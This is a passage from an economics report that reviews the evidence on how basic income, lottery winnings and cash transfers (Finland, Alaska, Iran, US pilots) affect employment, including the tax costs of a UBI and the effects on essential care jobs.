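Finland tested the opposite change in 2017 and 2018. The government stopped reducing an existing benefit as people earned, rather than adding a new benefit that shrank with earnings. The social insurance agency randomly selected 2,000 of the roughly 175,000 people receiving minimum unemployment benefits, and participation was compulsory. For two years, participants got €560 a month, tax-free, whether or not they found work. This was about what they had been getting after tax, so people without jobs became no richer. Participants also no longer had to look for work or attend employment programs to keep the money.

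The reward for taking a job rose substantially. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2021) calculated in *Removing Welfare Traps* that the share of a new wage a person would lose to taxes and reduced benefits fell from 66 to 43 percent for a job paying €2,000 a month, roughly what a full-time cleaner earned.

Yet employment hardly changed in the first year. People in the control group worked 49 days on average, and recipients worked 1.5 days more, with a margin of error from about 2 days fewer to 5 days more. In the second year recipients worked 6.6 days more than the control group's 77, a statistically significant difference. But in January 2018 the government started cutting unemployment benefits for people who did too little work or training. The new rule applied mainly to the control group, so the second-year figure combines the effects of two policies. The official evaluation by the Ministry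 of Social Affairs and Health and Kela (2020) has the same problem, because it measured employment from November 2017 to October 2018. In a more recent review, *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment*, Salokangas, Sirniö and colleagues still treat the second-year gain as confounded.

Verho and colleagues suspect that many participants could not get the jobs that had become more worthwhile. Many had been unemployed for a long time, a third had only basic schooling, and about 16 percent had a recorded disability. For them, being able to keep the benefit may matter less than finding an employer who will hire them.

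In Finland's trial, dropping the duty to look for work did not reduce employment. But the trial can't show whether people who already have jobs would leave them, because it didn't include employed people. The government had wanted to include them, but the tax authority could not change its systems in time. The trial is therefore much more informative about laid-off workers who might move into essential jobs than about the people who already do them.

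### What lottery winners do

Lotteries provide the best evidence on larger amounts, because chance decides who gets the money and the winners can keep it for life. In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023) used tax records to follow 90,731 Americans of working age who won at least $30,000 between 1999 and 2016. They compared recent winners with people who won in later years, since both groups play the lottery. The two groups' earnings followed the same path until the win. The winners' earnings then fell by about 11 percent and stayed down for at least five years.

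For each $100 won after tax, households earned about $2.30 less per year. To compare this with a regular payment, the researchers worked out how much a winner could spend each year if the prize had to last until age 80. On that basis, households earned 52 cents less for each dollar of unearned income. The average prize was worth about $7,500 a year, but the median was $1,900.

Households in the top quarter by income gave up 67 cents of earnings per dollar, compared with 31 cents in the bottom quarter. But low-income winners were more likely to stop working. Each $100,000 reduced employment by 5.2 percentage points among winners in the bottom quarter and 2.3 points in the top quarter. Well-paid winners can give up a lot of income by working less or taking an easier job, while low-paid winners have less to give up even if they stop working. For an employer that relies on low-paid staff, the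 employment figures therefore matter more than the smaller loss of earnings.

The data also cover older workers, whom OpenResearch and the German trial left out. Among winners aged 62 to 64, each $100,000 raised the share who left work for at least a year by 5 percentage points, from 43 percent.

Larger prizes reduce earnings more in total, but Golosov and colleagues found that the reduction per dollar is smaller. For each $100 won, people who won between $30,000 and $300,000 earned over $5.50 less per year, while those who won more than $1 million earned less than $1 less. This is partly because nobody can cut their earnings below zero. The figure for smaller winners is harder to explain, because $100 buys only about $4.50 a year for life, which is less than the earnings they gave up. Perhaps they spent the money faster than the calculation assumes, in which case 52 cents is too high an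 estimate for monthly payments.

The evidence from Swedish lotteries is different. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) compared players who had the same chance of winning. It found a modest fall in earnings that was immediate, lasting and similar across ages, education levels and sexes. In a 2013 draft, *The Effect of Wealth on Household Labor Supply*, the team reported that the effect lasted more than ten years and found no sign that the response per krona depended on the size of the prize.

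### Why the lottery estimates differ

Economists often cite three estimates from lottery research of how much earnings fall for each extra dollar of unearned income. Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote produced the oldest, 11 cents, in 2001 from 194 people who had won major prizes in Massachusetts. The main Swedish estimate is 14 cents, and the newer American one is 52 cents. Someone who relied only on the first two would conclude that unearned income hardly affects work.

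Much of the gap comes from how researchers calculate the figure, especially how they spread the prize over the years. Suppose a 44-year-old wins $100,000 after tax and then earns $2,300 a year less. At an interest rate of 2.5 percent, the prize is worth about $4,070 a year until age 80, so the response is 56 cents per dollar. At 10 percent, the rate in the Massachusetts study, the prize is worth about $9,370 a year, so the same drop in earnings gives a response of 25 cents.

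Golosov and colleagues show how far such choices can move their own estimate:

- Starting from 52 cents, they count the prize before tax instead of after, as the Massachusetts study did. The estimate falls to 33 cents, because winners could never spend the part that went in tax.
- They then count only the winner's earnings, leaving out the spouse's and any self-employment income, and get 24 cents.
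- With an interest rate of 10 percent, they get 13 cents, close to the Massachusetts figure.

The results of the two American studies are largely consistent, and 52 cents is the more suitable figure for a staffing forecast because it covers everyone in the household and counts only money they could spend. A real interest rate of 10 percent was far above what winners could earn safely.

When the researchers put the Swedish figure on the same basis, it also rises, from 14 cents to 33, but remains well below 52. It rises mainly because the original estimate counted lost earnings after Sweden's high income taxes. Golosov and colleagues conclude that Americans do respond more than Swedes, and warn against using one country's estimate to predict the response in another.

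The people in the samples also differ. The winners in the large American study earned about as much as other taxpayers, but 61 percent were men and fewer were married. The median prize in the Massachusetts sample was much bigger, at $750,000. Vivalt and colleagues add that lottery players may be more willing to take risks than the people a guaranteed income would reach.

A winner who saves 90 percent of a prize for later is living on only the other 10 percent this year, so any change in her earnings this year should be compared with that 10 percent. American winners seem to save most of a prize and draw on it slowly. The researchers also estimated unearned income from the interest and dividends that winners reported, and got about $8,300 a year, close to the $7,500 from spreading the prize evenly. The recipients in Texas and Illinois spent nearly everything as it came, so their households'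 response per dollar is fairly comparable with the 52 cents for lottery winners, even though their payments lasted three years and a prize could last a lifetime.

### The child tax credit of 2021

In 2021, the US government paid nearly all parents something close to a guaranteed income. For that year only, Congress raised the maximum child tax credit from $2,000 per child to $3,600 for children under 6 and $3,000 for older ones. Parents no longer needed any earnings to qualify, and half of the money arrived in monthly payments from July to December.

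In *Estimating Income Effects on Earnings using the 2021 Child Tax Credit Expansion*, Lippold and Łuczywek (2023) compared parents of children born in December 2015 with otherwise very similar parents of children born in January 2016, who qualified for $600 more because of the credit's age limit. In tax records, the extra $600 reduced employment among low-income parents by 2 percent in 2021 and 1.1 percent in 2022. Corinth and Mayhew report that these results imply income elasticities of employment of −0.34 for all parents of young children and −0.5 for those with low incomes, two to three times the average in the large pilots.

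Most other research on the expansion found a smaller response. Schanzenbach and Strain (2024) review this research in *Employment and Labor Supply Responses to the Child Tax Credit Expansion* and conclude that employment did not fall in broad groups such as mothers as a whole. They did find that it fell among mothers with little education, who gained the most from the expansion. A moderate response in that group could easily disappear in an average over all parents, many of whom gained little.

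The studies that found no effect mostly compared employment before and after the payments began. Schools were reopening and vaccines were arriving in the same months, which makes any effect of the credit hard to isolate. Lippold and Łuczywek avoid this problem by comparing parents on either side of the birthday cutoff, who lived through the same year. However, they measure the response to a difference of only $600. A $12,000 payment is twenty times as large, and parents who give up a few shifts for a small temporary bonus may not give up twenty times as many for a large one. Earlier research that compared December and January births also gives reason for caution. According to Corinth and Mayhew, one team found a very large fall in mothers' employment when a baby's birth date brought an extra year of tax benefits, while another team studied the same rule using tax records and found no response.

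### The estimates on one scale

The table compares these results with those of the recent pilots. The last column applies each elasticity to a $1,000 monthly payment to a household with an income of $30,000 a year, which raises its income by 40 percent.

| Evidence | Payment and recipients | Earnings given up per dollar | Income elasticity of employment | Fall in employment at $1,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
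| Recent large US pilots (Corinth and Mayhew; Vivalt and colleagues) | $300 to $1,000 a month for 9 months to 3 years; mostly low-income adults | 28 to 29 cents per household, depending on the revision (OpenResearch only) | −0.18 | 7% |
| US negative income tax (Burtless) | Guarantee near the poverty line, mostly for 3 to 5 years; low- and middle-income families | 40 to 66 cents per couple in Seattle-Denver, including the effect of withdrawal | −0.11 to −0.18, for hours and without the effect of withdrawal | 4 to 7% of hours |
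| Finland (Verho and colleagues) | €560 a month for 2 years in place of an equal benefit; unemployed people | No loss found | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Massachusetts lottery (Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote) | Median prize of $750,000; 194 winners | 11 cents per winner, before tax | Not available | Not available |
| Swedish lotteries (Cesarini and colleagues) | One-off or installment prizes; lottery players | 33 cents per household | −0.17 | 7% |
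| US lotteries (Golosov and colleagues) | Prizes worth $7,500 a year for life on average; working-age winners | 52 cents per household | about −0.36 | 14% |
| Child tax credit, birthday cutoff (Lippold and Łuczywek) | $600 in one year; parents of young children | Not available | −0.34, or −0.5 for low incomes | 14%, or 20% for low incomes |
| Child tax credit, broad groups (Schanzenbach and Strain) | Up to $1,600 more per child in one year; parents | Not available | Near zero | Near zero |

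The elasticity for American lottery winners is a rough conversion. Each $100,000 won was worth about $4,500 a year, or 13 percent of a winner's average wage. It reduced employment by 3.7 percentage points from 79 percent, a fall of about 4.7 percent.

Most of the evidence implies that $1,000 a month would reduce work by 4 to 14 percent in a household living on $30,000. This range excludes the near-zero results for broad groups of parents, because many of those parents gained little. An estimate of about 7 percent has the best support, since a large randomized trial and the Swedish lotteries both point to it. The 20 percent figure relies on extrapolating a long way from the effect of a $600 bonus. In a household with $60,000 and one recipient, all these percentages would be half as large. Under a UBI, both partners in a couple would get the money, so a $60,000 household's income would rise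 by 40 percent, the same as in a $30,000 household with one recipient.

None of these estimates implies a mass withdrawal from work. Even the 20 percent estimate leaves four out of five workers in their jobs, and people who won more than $1 million in a lottery gave up less than $10,000 in yearly earnings per million. But reducing the payment as people earn more could make the fall in work larger than this range, as it may have done for the single mothers in Seattle and Denver who cut their hours by almost a third. The range is also wide enough to matter to an employer. If its staff responded like everyone else, a nursing home with 50 aides would lose two at the low end and seven at the high end.

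## What happens when everyone is paid, with no end date?

Unlike the trials, a national UBI would reach everyone, have no planned end and need taxes to pay for it. Some of these differences would probably lead people to work more, and others to work less.

Paying everyone could increase employment by raising local spending. If everyone in a town has more money, people eat out more and fix their roofs sooner, so restaurants and roofers hire. Someone who would otherwise have stayed at home may take one of those jobs. A trial with 1,000 recipients spread around Chicago and Dallas adds too little spending for employers to notice. Any spending it does add also helps the control group, so comparing the two groups would miss the effect.

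Attitudes toward work could change as well. A trial participant who quits still lives among people who work, but under a UBI more of the neighbors might be at home too. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) describes German research on the strength of the social norm that people should work. People who had been unemployed for a long time became much more satisfied with their lives when they retired, while people who retired from a job did not. Unemployment had apparently bothered the first group partly because others expected them to have a job. A norm that strong would keep many people working when a UBI began, but it could weaken over the following decades.

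People could also plan early retirement or long training around a payment that lasts for life. Few people face such decisions in any one year, so the full effect could take a generation to appear.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has the longest record of paying nearly everyone. The state invests part of its oil royalties in a fund, and since 1982 it has paid a yearly dividend to almost everyone who has lived there for at least 12 months, including children. Between 1982 and 2015 the amount ranged from $331 to $2,072. In October 2026, nearly 600,000 Alaskans began receiving $1,000 each plus $200 for energy costs, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026).

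Everyone in Alaska gets the dividend, so researchers can't compare Alaskans who get it with Alaskans who don't. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, instead built a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted average of other states chosen to match Alaska's employment, industries, ages and education from 1977 to 1981. For employment, the best match combined Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. If the dividend made people stop working, employment in the real Alaska should have fallen below employment in the synthetic one after 1982. To see how large a gap could arise by chance, they repeated the exercise 1,836 times for other states and years, where no dividend had begun.

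From 1982 to 2014, employment averaged 0.1 percentage points higher in Alaska than in the synthetic state, with a margin of error from 3.0 points lower to 3.3 points higher. The share of the population working part-time was 1.8 percentage points, or 17 percent, higher in Alaska.

The margin of error in this result is too wide to show that a UBI would not reduce employment, though people often cite it as evidence of that. Total dividends have averaged about 7 percent of what Alaskans earn from work. If Alaskans responded like recipients in the large American pilots, with an elasticity of −0.18, employment would fall by about 1.3 percent, or 0.8 percentage points. The Alaskan data are too imprecise to distinguish a fall of that size from no change.

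The part-time result depends on which states Alaska is compared with. When Jones and Marinescu used the same mix of states for both outcomes, the rise in part-time work shrank to 1.1 points and was no longer statistically significant, while employment rose by 3.2 points. When they compared Alaska only with Washington, the part-time effect was close to zero. If part-time work did rise, they can't tell whether full-time workers cut their hours or people without jobs took part-time ones. Married women account for most of the estimated increase.

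### Did local spending create jobs in Alaska?

Jones and Marinescu think that the money led some people to work less, that spending it created jobs for others, and that these two effects canceled out. They estimated each effect from earlier research. The average household received about $3,900 a year, worth about $119,000 over a lifetime. If people responded as Swedish lottery winners did to a prize of that size, the first effect would lower employment by 1.7 percentage points.

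For local spending, they started with an average dividend of $1,495 per resident in 2010 dollars:

- People spend about half of it, and 69 percent of that spending goes to local goods and services. This leaves about $516 per resident.
- Each $100,000 of extra spending creates about 1.9 jobs, so $516 per resident creates about one job for every 100 residents.

This raises employment by 1 point, and the two effects together lower it by 0.7 points. The observed change of +0.1 points is higher, but the difference is much smaller than the margin of error.

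They also looked for signs of the extra spending in particular industries. Local spending should support jobs in restaurants and construction, but not in industries that sell mostly to customers elsewhere. As expected, employment fell in industries that sell elsewhere and hardly changed in local ones. But the synthetic state matched the real one very poorly in both groups of industries before 1982, so this is weak evidence.

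Even if the explanation is right, a hospital might still struggle to find staff. Total employment would hold up because restaurants and builders were hiring, and they would be recruiting some of the same people as the hospital laundry. Extra spending also creates more jobs when many people are out of work than when few are, and some of the estimates behind the calculation come from the years around the 2008 financial crisis, when unemployment was high. In a town where every employer is already short of staff, extra spending would mostly push up wages and prices.

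The demand effect would also be weaker in a tax-funded national program. Alaska's dividend brings money into the state from investments around the world. A tax-funded program moves money between people in the same country, so total spending rises only to the extent that recipients spend more of it than taxpayers would have.

### Two other readings of the Alaskan data

Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer (2023), in *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes*, doubt that anyone can separate the dividend's effect from Alaska's long-run trends. The first payment came only five years after the Trans-Alaska Pipeline was finished, a project that had transformed the state's labor market. Alaska also repealed an income tax with rates from 3 to 14.5 percent in 1980, and the repeal would have encouraged work just before the dividend started. Jones and Marinescu found no effect of the repeal, but they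 had only two years of data in which to detect one.

Bibler and colleagues used the timing of the checks instead. Most Alaskans receive the dividend in the fall, and its size changes from year to year. Since 1985, new oil revenue has supplied only 2 to 3 percent of the fund's yearly growth, so a large dividend isn't simply a sign of a local oil boom. If the money affects work soon after it arrives, people should work a different amount in the months after a large dividend than in the months after a small one.

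The study found that, between 1994 and 2017, each extra $1,000 per person led employed women to work 1.25 fewer hours a week in the months after the payment, with the decline concentrated among mothers of young children. But men became 1.7 percentage points more likely to have a job, probably because people were spending their dividends and businesses needed staff. Overall, an extra $1,000 per person reduced the amount of work by 1.6 percent in those months, or 0.8 percent over the whole year.

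This method detects only short-run responses, so it would miss a woman who works less every month because she expects a dividend each October. Alaskans know roughly when the money is coming, and under a standard economic model, they would spread its effects over the year. But they respond when it arrives, which suggests that a monthly UBI would affect work differently from one large yearly check.

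Feinberg and Kuehn published a more negative estimate in 2018. As Bibler and colleagues describe it, a 10 percent increase in the dividend was associated with about 1 percent less work for men and slightly more than 1 percent less for women. These elasticities are not comparable with the −0.18 from the pilots, because they measure the response to a percentage change in the dividend rather than in total household income.

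Feinberg and Kuehn compared Alaskans with other Alaskans, so their method leaves out any jobs that local spending creates for everyone. Like an individual trial, it should give a more negative result than Jones and Marinescu's comparison between states. But Bibler and colleagues point out a more serious problem. The survey did not record how much each household received, so Feinberg and Kuehn estimated it from family size. Because they also adjusted for year-to-year changes, their result comes from comparing larger families with smaller ones. Parents of four might work less than parents of one even if there were no dividend.

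All three studies examine a payment too small to live on. Jones and Marinescu argue that the results may still apply to larger amounts, because Swedish lottery winners' response per krona did not clearly depend on the size of the prize. This is plausible for small cuts in hours, but less so for quitting. A care aide can't quit for $1,200 a year, but if she and her partner received $30,000 between them, they could manage for some time on one wage. Alaska's legislature set the 2026 dividend in that year's House Bill 263, so residents can count on a payment every year but don't know how much it will be.

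### Iran's payments to 70 million people

Iran has made much larger payments relative to people's incomes. In December 2010, the government raised bread and energy prices to between two and nine times their previous level and began sending cash to nearly everyone to compensate. IGC's *Do cash transfers make the poor work less?*, a summary by the researchers who studied the program, puts the payment at $90 per person a month, adjusted for local prices. A family of four received 55 percent of what a minimum-wage worker earned. In *Cash transfers and labor supply*, Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei (2018) calculate the transfers at 28 percent of median household income per person.

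The government had planned to pay only the poorest third, but it could not identify them, so it paid everybody. This was useful for research because people did not have to be poor or out of work to qualify.

Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei compared people who were already receiving the money with those in the about 30 percent of households that had not registered in time and waited three months longer. Those already receiving it did not cut back on work relative to those still waiting. The researchers also compared people for whom the payment was large with people for whom it was small. Mostafavi Dehzooei's *Cash transfers and labor supply*, an earlier version of the study in a doctoral dissertation, reports that the payment minus the household's extra energy costs equaled 49 percent of spending in the poorest fifth of households and 5 percent in the richest. The poorer group did not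 reduce its work more than the richer group.

The published paper reports no fall in hours or in labor force participation, and increases among women and self-employed men. Women may have used the money for childcare or transport, and shopkeepers may have bought more stock. A 2017 draft, Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei's *Cash Transfers and Labor Supply*, found that only young people with weak ties to the labor market worked less.

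This is better evidence than Alaska's that a large universal payment need not reduce work, but it has several problems. International sanctions tightened in 2011 and the economy stopped growing, so workers who might have quit in good times could have been afraid to. The study's comparisons remove the average effect of the sanctions, but they can't show how people would have responded if jobs had been easy to find.

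The comparison with late registrants also assumes that those households did not cut their work before the first deposit arrived. If they had trusted the government to pay them for years, they could have done so, and the two groups would have looked the same even if the program reduced work. Mostafavi Dehzooei argues that this did not happen, because poor families could not borrow against future payments and had little reason to expect the program to last. That is probably true, but it makes Iran less useful as a test of permanent payments, because people who doubt that a payment will last won't retire on it. Their doubts were reasonable, since President Hassan Rouhani proposed ending the transfers in late 2017, though parliament overruled him.

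Finally, part of the payment made up for the cheap bread and fuel that Iranians had lost. Most people still gained, but by less than the deposits suggest. The financing was also unusual. IGC's summary notes that removing energy subsidies probably made the economy more efficient, whereas a rich country without such subsidies would have to raise ordinary taxes.

### Casino dividends, a Canadian town and Kenyan villages

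Members of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, in North Carolina, receive a share of the profits from the tribe's casino. The payments are unconditional and have no end date, so recipients can plan their lives around them. Two papers, one by Jones and Marinescu and the other by Bibler and colleagues, cite a 2010 study by Akee and colleagues that found no effect on how much people worked.

This is useful evidence about permanent payments, but recipients are a small part of the region's population. Their spending is unlikely to affect the local labor market much, and most of the people they compete with for jobs don't get the dividend. The casino profits that fund it come largely from gamblers, so workers don't face a new tax. The casino also needs dealers, cleaners and cooks, so it is hard to separate the effect of the dividend from the effect of a new employer nearby.

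In Canada's Mincome experiment, everyone in the town of Dauphin, Manitoba, was eligible for a guaranteed income, so the experiment could capture changes in attitudes and local hiring that would not occur if recipients were scattered. But the payments lasted only a few years, and taxpayers elsewhere covered most of the cost. The payments also shrank as people earned more, so any change in work would combine the income effect, the substitution effect and neighbors' influence on each other.

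The charity GiveDirectly has made long-term payments to whole villages in Kenya, again with money from outside. Many people in poor rural areas farm or trade for themselves, and cash can buy them seed, animals or stock that makes their work more productive. A salaried nurse in a rich country has no similar use for it. This may partly explain why a 2015 review cited by Jones and Marinescu found that cash transfers in developing countries did not reduce work.

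The Gulf states may be an example of permanent payments reducing work. Mostafavi Dehzooei writes that Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have offered their citizens $600 to $4,000 a month, and that few women and young people there are in the labor force. Nobody has measured how much the money contributes to this, and social rules about women's work would keep participation low even without the payments. Still, these are the only permanent payments discussed here that a person could live on, and they give no reason to assume that large payments are harmless.

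### What $15,000 each would cost

Dynan and colleagues consider a UBI of $15,000 a year for each person in the United States. This is slightly below the poverty line for someone living alone and less than two-thirds of the average Social Security retirement benefit. The UBI would cost more than $5 trillion a year, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defense and interest.

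The $5 trillion is the gross cost. Much of the money would go to people who pay it back in taxes, so the net transfer between people is smaller. But the government would still have to collect the full amount, and the tax rates needed to do so would affect everyone who earns.

Replacing existing benefits would pay for part of a UBI, at the expense of people who now depend on those benefits. Research cited by Dynan and colleagues finds that a UBI would send much more of the money to households with no children, elderly people or disabled people in them, and more to the middle class relative to the poor. To protect current recipients, the government would have to keep many of the old programs or set the UBI higher.

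Paying children the same amount as adults would also make the effect on parents very large. A family of four would get $60,000. If the family already earned $60,000, its income before the new taxes would double. No experiment has tested anything close to this; the payment in the OpenResearch trial raised the average household's income by 40 percent.

Economic growth from AI would gradually make a UBI easier to afford. In the most disruptive scenario that Dynan and colleagues consider, GDP is about 9 percent higher after ten years than it would have been otherwise, and 35 percent higher after thirty. All the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population, so the government would have to tax them to get any of it.

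### How the tax changes the amount of work

Suppose a country has 100 people, 50 of whom work and earn an average of $60,000, for a total of $3 million. A UBI of $15,000 for everyone costs $1.5 million, so a new 50 percent tax on earnings would pay for it if nobody changed how much they work. These numbers are invented, but the ratio of cost to total earnings is roughly realistic for the United States.

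| Yearly earnings | New tax | UBI | Change in income | Kept from an extra $100 of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $15,000 | +$15,000 | $50 |
| $20,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 | +$5,000 | $50 |
| $30,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $0 | $50 |
| $60,000 | $30,000 | $15,000 | −$15,000 | $50 |

A care aide who earns $30,000 is as rich as before, so there is no income effect, but she may turn down an extra shift because she now gets half as much for it. An engineer who earns $60,000 is poorer and so has a reason to work more, but keeping less of each extra dollar is a reason to work less.

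Every dollar one person receives comes from someone else, so gains and losses across the whole country add up to zero. The income effects therefore tend to cancel out, while the substitution effects all reduce work. The tax, which the trials left out, could affect the total amount of work more than the cash does.

The income effects won't cancel exactly. In the American lottery study by Golosov and colleagues, high-income winners gave up more earnings per dollar won, but low-income winners were more likely to stop working. If high earners respond as strongly to losing money as to gaining it, a tax-funded UBI could leave total earnings almost unchanged while nursing homes lost staff.

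To estimate the combined result for a real country, economists build a model of the whole economy. They start with thousands of simulated households that differ in age, skill and savings. Each household chooses how much to work and save, given its wages, its taxes and the UBI. The model adds up everyone's work and savings, calculates how much firms would produce and what wages they would pay, and checks whether tax revenue covers the UBI payments. If it doesn't, the tax rate goes up and the households choose again. The computer repeats this until wages, savings and the government's budget are consistent.

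The step that raises the tax rate can make a large difference. In the country of 100 people, suppose total earnings fall by 2 percent for every 10 points of tax. A 50 percent tax then raises only $1.35 million, $150,000 too little. Raising the rate brings in more money but reduces earnings again, and the budget balances at about 56 percent, with earnings 11 percent lower. The table repeats the calculation for stronger responses and for a smaller UBI.

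| Fall in earnings per 10 points of tax | UBI of $5,000 | UBI of $15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% tax, earnings fall 3% | 56% tax, earnings fall 11% |
| 4% | 18% tax, earnings fall 7% | 69% tax, earnings fall 28% |
| 6% | 19% tax, earnings fall 11% | No tax rate raises enough money |

The assumed response to taxes hardly changes the tax rate needed for the smaller payment, but it determines whether the larger one is costly, ruinous or impossible. Economists who disagree only moderately about that response can therefore reach very different conclusions about a generous UBI.

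Burtless's averages from the 1970s experiments imply a weaker response for husbands than any of these. It is a little under 1 percent for every 10 percentage points of tax, assuming they paid no other taxes. But the new tax would come on top of existing ones. If a worker already loses 25 cents of each dollar, another 50 points would cut what she keeps from 75 cents to 25, a fall of two-thirds. Over decades, people might also train less for better-paid jobs if most of the extra pay went to tax. For both reasons, the response is likely to be stronger than the experiments suggest, though nobody knows how much stronger.

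### Why national models disagree

Dynan and colleagues cite three models of this kind, by Conesa, Li and Li (2023), Daruich and Fernández (2024) and Luduvice (2024), and note that they reached "a range of conclusions". Such models can give different results even if they assume the same response to cash, because a UBI also changes taxes and often other benefits. A small UBI that replaces existing programs may need no new tax, and could encourage work if the old benefits shrank quickly as people earned more. A UBI large enough to live on, added to existing government spending, requires roughly the tax rates in the table.

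A worker who spends all her pay would hardly notice the difference between a tax on consumption and an equivalent tax on earnings. If she earns $30,000, a 50 percent income tax leaves her with $15,000 to spend, and a 100 percent sales tax doubles all prices, so her $30,000 buys only what $15,000 did before. The advantage of a consumption tax is that people who live on profits or savings also pay it, so the rate can be lower. According to Dynan and colleagues, Korinek and Lockwood proposed a UBI funded this way in 2026.

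Taxing capital would not at first change what workers take home from an extra shift. But people would save and invest less, or move their money abroad, and workers with fewer or older machines usually produce less and earn less. This effect would not appear in a model that covers only the first year, but it might outweigh all the others over fifty years. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* favors capital taxes because, in its model, most income goes to the owners of computers and robots once AI can do all essential work. Before that point, a smaller share of income comes from capital, so funding the same UBI would require a higher capital tax rate.

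Savings could rise or fall. People with a guaranteed income have less need to save for emergencies. But if the UBI replaces benefits available only to people with few assets, recipients no longer have to keep their savings low to qualify.

None of these taxes removes every reason to work less. If workers pay for the UBI, they keep less of each extra dollar they earn. If owners of capital pay for it, workers keep their full wages but are richer, so the income effect measured in the trials applies to nearly all of them. A care aide who earns $30,000 and pays nothing toward the UBI would see her income rise by 50 percent. At the pilots' elasticity of −0.18, employment among people like her who live alone would fall by about 9 percent, before counting any jobs that local spending creates or any raises employers offer to keep workers.

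Dynan and colleagues suggest that policymakers may not worry much about people working less if AI permanently leaves the country with too few jobs. That is reasonable for employment overall but not for care work, because Dynan and colleagues also expect people to keep wanting human care as the population ages.

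## Would essential jobs be the ones people leave?

If 7 percent of workers stopped working, the loss would inconvenience clothing shops but endanger dialysis patients. No guaranteed income trial appears to have published how many people left each occupation while receiving the money. Corinth and Mayhew compared the randomized American pilots by the share of people doing any paid work, so a part-time courier and a full-time nurse count the same.

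Even with perfect records of people's jobs, the trials are too small to answer the question. About 580 of OpenResearch's 1,000 recipients had a job at the start. If one in ten of those, or 58, were care aides, the average response would mean about 4 of them leaving because of the payments, and a response twice as strong would mean about 8. If 30 percent of aides would have left anyway over the same period, a comparison with 116 aides in the control group would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, roughly twice the difference between the two responses.

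### The jobs recipients held afterward

The closest evidence on occupations comes from the Seattle-Denver negative income tax experiment. In *Online Appendix for "The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance"*, Price and Song (2025) compared the last recorded occupations of adults who had received three years of payments with those of adults who had received none, using published ratings of how physical, repetitive or mentally demanding each occupation is.

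About half of these adults had not worked before the experiment or had earned less than 1.5 times the minimum wage. Recipients in this half ended up in slightly more physical occupations than the control group, by about 0.09 standard deviations, and 1.7 points lower on a prestige scale on which the group averaged 35. If the money had helped them escape hard, low-status work for good, the opposite should have happened. Adults who had earned more showed no clear change. Recipients also did not move toward industries with lower pay or less educated workers.

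Price and Song measured recipients' jobs after the payments had stopped, so the result shows which jobs people went back to, not which ones they had left. An aide could have quit a nursing home in the first year, lived on the payment for two more, and returned to similar work when it ended. Time away from work may also have cost recipients experience, so that employers hired them into lower-level jobs. The result suggests that workers would return to physical jobs after a temporary program, but it doesn't show whether they would do so under a payment with no end date.

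The experiment may also have led people to retire earlier. *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance* (Price and Song, 2017) traced participants through four decades of Social Security records. Adults who received the payments were 3.3 percentage points less likely to work in a given year between 1978 and 2013, and their loss of earnings was largest between the ages of 50 and 60. They were also more likely to apply for disability benefits. In the 2025 appendix, the clearest increase in applications was for muscle, bone and joint problems, which are common among people in physical jobs. This hints that older workers in those jobs are among the most likely to stop working. However, the researchers tested several conditions and could match only 45 percent of the parents to their records.

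OpenResearch's data on job quality allow a rough test of whether people left the worst jobs. Vivalt and colleagues scored working participants' jobs on pay, benefits, stability and daily experience. If the payment had mainly drawn people out of bad jobs, the jobs of recipients who kept working should have scored higher on average. If the missing 6.5 percent of workers would have had jobs one standard deviation worse than average, their absence would have raised the average score by about 0.07 standard deviations, but the trial rules out an increase of more than 0.022. Unless the payment also made other recipients' jobs worse, the jobs that people gave up or turned down were, on average, at most about a third of a standard deviation below the mean. This is evidence against the idea that people mainly left the worst jobs, though the score does not distinguish hospital jobs from shop jobs.

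In Mincome, the Canadian experiment, participants who explained why they had stopped working typically mentioned care work, illness or disability, uneven job opportunities, or education (Calnitsky and Latner, 2017). Most of these reasons could apply to someone in any job. The exception is illness or disability, because a bad back forces people out of physical work such as home care sooner than desk work such as bookkeeping.

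### Why hard jobs could still lose more

Economic theory suggests that income support could make unpleasant jobs especially hard to fill, because people with more money usually demand a larger sum to put up with the same discomfort. Suppose a woman living on $30,000 a year would work nights in a care home instead of days in a shop if it raised her income by 10 percent, or $3,000. A guaranteed income of $12,000 raises her income to $42,000. If she still wants 10 percent more, the care home now has to offer $4,200 above the shop's wage. The lowest wage she would accept has therefore risen by $1,200 more for the night job than for the day job.

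Low pay and fixed shifts, both common in care work, could also make people more likely to leave. In the OpenResearch trial, recipients were somewhat more likely to insist on flexible hours, though that result is no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

Some supporters of basic income hope it will give workers a backstop that lets them demand better conditions and higher wages, an idea that *Basic Income and the Labour Market* (Green, 2023) examines. An aide would benefit from this, but the effect on her patients depends on whether her employer can meet her demands before she leaves.

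Bernhard and colleagues, who ran the German trial, use a model of job search to show that a payment can also make people less choosy. A payment makes someone with very little money much better off out of work, so she can wait for a better offer. But if the payment is already large, increasing it improves her life out of work only a little. In some versions of the model, she then accepts jobs she would previously have refused, because she can take more of their value as good conditions and less as wages.

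If people on a large guaranteed income start choosing jobs for their working conditions, employers who can make work pleasant cheaply will benefit. A nursing home can offer better rosters and more lifting equipment, but it still needs staff on Christmas night. Workers could move from care homes to garden centers without any fall in total employment, and the trials' headline results would not show the move.

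In the German trial, recipients did not change employers more often than the control group, which surprised the researchers. Weak evidence suggests that they chose workplaces nearer home. The trial was so small that it could easily have missed a change in one type of job.

### Reasons to stay that have little to do with pay

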